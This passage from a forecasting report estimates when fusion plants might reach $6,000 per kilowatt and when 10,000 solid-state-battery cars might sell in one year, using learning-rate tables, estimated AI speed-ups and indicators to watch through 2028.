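Böhnlein and colleagues found an average estimate of $12,592 per kilowatt for a first magnetic fusion plant and $6,086 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars and excluding interest. At their 7 percent cost of capital, a plant that costs $6,000 per kilowatt and runs at 75 percent of capacity for 30 years would produce electricity at roughly $120 per megawatt-hour, compared with about $220 for the first plant. The cost forecast estimates when plants will reach $6,000 per kilowatt.

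Going from $12,592 to $6,086 over ten plants requires an experience rate of about 20 percent. Böhnlein and colleagues' simulations of the full cost of electricity imply even more, over 30 percent, which they call very optimistic. The study by Tang and colleagues at ETH Zurich, covered earlier, derived 2 to 8 percent. (Böhnlein and colleagues quote it as 8 to 20 percent, which appears to be the range it found in other projections.)

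The table shows how many plants the industry would have to build. The low and high first-plant costs are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the distribution that Böhnlein and colleagues fitted to the published estimates.

| Cost of first plant, per kilowatt | At 20% per doubling | At 8% | At 5% | At 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6,400 (low) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| $12,600 (middle) | 10 | 480 | 23,000 | Over 100 billion |
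| $20,000 (high) | 42 | 22,000 | 12 million | Never in practice |

At the middle cost and an 8 percent learning rate, the industry needs 480 plants, or almost nine doublings. If each had a capacity of one gigawatt, they would supply about a tenth of the electricity the world generates today. At 5 percent, it would need 23,000 plants, which would supply about five times the current world total. So in the middle row, only the top of the ETH range reaches the target with a plausible number of plants.

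American utilities went from one reactor to about a hundred in roughly thirty years, doubling the number every four to five years. At four years per doubling, a fusion industry that opened its first plant in 2038 would reach 480 plants in the mid-2070s. AI could help more by cutting the first plant's cost than by speeding up research. If automated construction cut that cost by 15 percent, which is within the range estimated earlier for reactor civil works, 124 plants would be enough instead of 480, and the industry would get there about eight years sooner. Cutting construction from eight years to five would also save interest, lowering the capital cost per unit of electricity by about 8 percent.

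The chance of reaching $6,000 by 2060 is probably below 10 percent (J). Most of that chance comes from the top row of the table, which assumes a cheap first plant. That row deserves less weight than the published estimates give it, because Böhnlein and colleagues expect first plants to cost much more than the studies assume.

### Solid-state batteries: promises and production

A solid-state battery replaces the liquid electrolyte with a solid one, which should let it store more energy and make it less likely to catch fire. Its developers have also changed their target dates.

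| Company | Earlier target | Latest target |
|---|---|---|
| Toyota | Early 2020s (announced in 2017), later 2026 | 2028 |
| QuantumScape | A production line with Volkswagen by 2025 (announced in 2018) | 2027 |
| Samsung SDI | 2027 | Second half of 2027 |

Toyota began work on solid-state batteries in 2008 and holds more than 1,300 patents on them, according to Huxiu's *充电10分钟、续航3000里，丰田电动汽车想超车了？* (2026), which also reports the slip to 2028. *Honda has a new partner for the advancement of solid-state battery technology* (Hively, 2026) gives QuantumScape's date as 2027. Samsung SDI is also keeping to 2027 and has now named the plant, in Ulsan, South Korea, according to Gasgoo's *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027* (2026). LG Energy Solution expects the batteries to reach phones long before cars because large cells are still hard to make, and it thinks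 their use in cars is a decade away, according to *The company that just opened America's newest battery plant* (Popa, 2026).

*Solid-State Production Timelines* (Hawkins, 2026) compares the claims of five leading programmes with what they had shown by September. The most useful finding for the forecast is that all five have working cells in a laboratory or a test vehicle, but none runs a large factory line making cells for sale. Hawkins concludes that the delays have been in manufacturing scale-up rather than cell chemistry.

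Huxiu gives some reasons. Sulfide electrolytes, the type Toyota chose, need a production line almost free of moisture and oxygen, and they cost more than 5 million yuan a tonne. An all-solid cell costs about 2.2 yuan per watt-hour to make (roughly $310 per kilowatt-hour at seven yuan to the dollar), compared with 0.3 yuan ($43) for a cell with a liquid electrolyte. Few companies make sulfide electrolytes. Factorial, another of the five, has just partnered with one of them, Mitsui Kinzoku (Johnson (2026), in *Solid-state battery maker Factorial secures another big partnership*).

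Chinese car makers have taken the easier route of semi-solid cells, which keep some liquid electrolyte and can be made on modified versions of existing production lines. They installed 31.7 gigawatt-hours of these cells in 2025, 3.7 times as much as in 2024. A forecast question about solid-state batteries has to exclude semi-solid cells, or a company could meet the target with them.

### Tests that take calendar time

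Car makers need to know how a cell ages before they guarantee it for years. If a cell has to survive 1,000 full cycles, with three hours to charge and three to discharge, the test takes 250 days. Cells also age while they sit unused, which laboratories measure by storing them for a year or more. A test car also needs to go through a winter and a summer. Heat can speed up ageing, but it may also trigger reactions that would not happen in normal use.

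AI can save time by rejecting bad cells early. If software could predict a cell's life from its first 100 cycles, a company would know after 25 days that a design was poor and could start on the next one. The final design would probably still need the full 250-day test, since a car maker pays for every battery that fails under warranty. A company that needed three rounds would then finish in 300 days instead of 750, if the software correctly rejected the first two designs.

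In batteries, AI's measured gains are in finding and mixing electrolytes, but nobody has published a measured gain in the manufacturing steps that Hawkins blames for the delays.

### When 10,000 solid-state cars will sell in a year

The event is that customers worldwide receive at least 10,000 cars with all-solid-state batteries in one calendar year. Semi-solid batteries do not count. At 80 kilowatt-hours per car, that is 0.8 gigawatt-hours of cells.

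| Step | Years without AI: low, middle, high | Basis | Speed-up from AI: low, middle, high (J) | Middle, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle the cell design | 0.5, 1, 2 | J; all five programmes have working cells | 1, 2, 5 | 0.5 |
| Pass the car maker's tests | 1, 2, 3 | J, from the cycle arithmetic above | 1, 1.2, 2 | 1.7 |
| Build the first large line | 1, 2, 3 | Factory times in China and the West, from Denain and Rivière; high J | 1, 1.1, 1.5 | 1.8 |
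| Raise yield to 10,000 cars a year | 0.5, 1.5, 4 | J, from Fraunhofer's scrap rates | 1, 1.2, 2 | 1.3 |
| Total | 3, 6.5, 12 | | | 5.2 |

AI moves the middle date from 2033 to early 2032. Correcting the companies' dates for past slippage gives a somewhat earlier date. In 2017, Toyota's plan implied a launch in about five years. Its current plan implies eleven years from 2017, or 2.2 times as long. Multiplying the wait for a launch planned two years from now by 2.2 gives 2031, though a launch could involve far fewer than 10,000 cars.

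The probabilities use the same spread as for fusion and an 80 percent chance of eventual success (J).

| By the end of | No AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 3% |
| 2030 | 14% | 25% |
| 2035 | 60% | 69% |
| 2040 | 75% | 78% |

The cost target is 0.6 yuan per watt-hour, twice what a liquid cell costs now. Some buyers might pay that much for longer range. Reaching the target from 2.2 yuan takes 5.8 doublings of cumulative production at an experience rate of 20 percent, the rate for lithium-ion batteries. There is no reliable count of all-solid cells produced so far, so the table is based on a figure of 0.5 gigawatt-hours (J) and on the assumption that output doubles every year after the first 10,000 cars.

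| Experience rate | Doublings | Total production needed | Year of sales in which it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (high, J) | 4.5 | 11 gigawatt-hours | Fourth |
| 20% (middle) | 5.8 | 28 gigawatt-hours | Sixth |
| 15% (low, the IEA's projection for lithium-ion) | 8.0 | 127 gigawatt-hours | Eighth |

If sales reach 10,000 cars in 2032, the middle case would be reached in 2037. It requires 28 gigawatt-hours of production, less than Chinese factories' output of semi-solid cells in 2025 alone. A new electrolyte that cut the starting cost by 20 percent would halve the production needed, to 14 gigawatt-hours.

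The price of the electrolyte could block this path. At 5,000 yuan a kilogram, even a tenth of a kilogram per kilowatt-hour would use up 500 of the 600 yuan that the target allows. Manufacturers therefore have to make the sulfide much cheaper or use a different material, and AI-assisted chemistry could matter most for this problem.

### Why the two answers differ

AI's overall speed-up is almost the same in the two forecasts, 1.22 for fusion and 1.24 for batteries. In both, AI speeds up design the most, and most of the remaining time goes into building and running things. AI saves more years for fusion, 2.6 compared with 1.3, because fusion would take longer to develop without AI.

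The cost forecasts differ much more, for reasons other than AI. Batteries need about six doublings of a small starting quantity, and a factory can double its output in about a year. A few factories could supply the 28 gigawatt-hours, which would equip 350,000 cars. Fusion needs about nine doublings even at the best rate the ETH researchers think likely, each taking several years, and each plant is a separate construction project.

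The next table changes one input at a time from its low to its high value and leaves the others in the middle.

| Forecast | Input | Range of dates |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion, first sale | Time to build the plant | 2035 to 2042 |
| Fusion, first sale | All four AI speed-ups | 2035 to 2041 |
| Fusion, first sale | Time to run it until it meets the test | 2037 to 2041 |
| Batteries, 10,000 cars | Time to raise yield | 2031 to 2034 |
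| Batteries, 10,000 cars | All four AI speed-ups | 2030 to 2033 |
| Batteries, 10,000 cars | Time to pass tests | 2031 to 2033 |

Changing all the AI speed-ups together has about as much effect as changing the most important duration. The first-plant cost matters most for fusion's price, since at the same 8 percent rate its low value leads to 2 plants and its high value to 22,000.

### What to watch until the end of 2028

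SPARC will provide the clearest evidence. If it reaches net energy by the end of 2028, the chance that a tokamak ever succeeds might rise from 70 to 85 percent, which would raise the probability of a sale by 2040 from 44 to about 56 percent. The expected date would hardly move, because most of the remaining time is construction. If SPARC is still 2.5 years from net energy at the end of 2028, the probability of a sale by 2040 falls to about 35 percent.

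Helion's date also falls within these two years. If Helion sells power from Orion by the end of 2028, that would settle the fusion question immediately. If Orion is finished but uses more electricity than it makes, Helion's chances should fall by more than half.

A signed construction contract for ARC would be better evidence of cost than any experiment. If the contract price were $8,000 per kilowatt and the experience rate were 8 percent, the industry would reach $6,000 after about 11 plants instead of 480. A cheap contract would support the forecast, but an overrun during construction would be equally strong evidence against it.

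Records from SPARC or DIII-D of how long each new control model takes to install and how many test runs it saves would be better evidence of AI's effect than the time SPARC takes from first plasma to net energy. Stronger magnets could also explain a fast start. The middle speed-up of 1.3 for running the first plant should go up if such records show whole campaigns getting shorter, and down to 1 if only the software work gets shorter.

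The main indicator for batteries is the number of cars delivered with all-solid cells. If one company has delivered 1,000 by the end of 2028, only the yield step is left, and the chance of 10,000 in a year by 2030 rises from 25 to nearly 80 percent. If no large line is running by then and the programmes are no further along, the chance of reaching 10,000 in a year by 2035 falls from 69 to about 58 percent. Scrap rates at Ulsan would give an earlier signal than sales, if Samsung SDI publishes them. The price of sulfide electrolyte is worth tracking separately, because at 5,000 yuan a kilogram solid-state cars could go on sale on time but remain a luxury.
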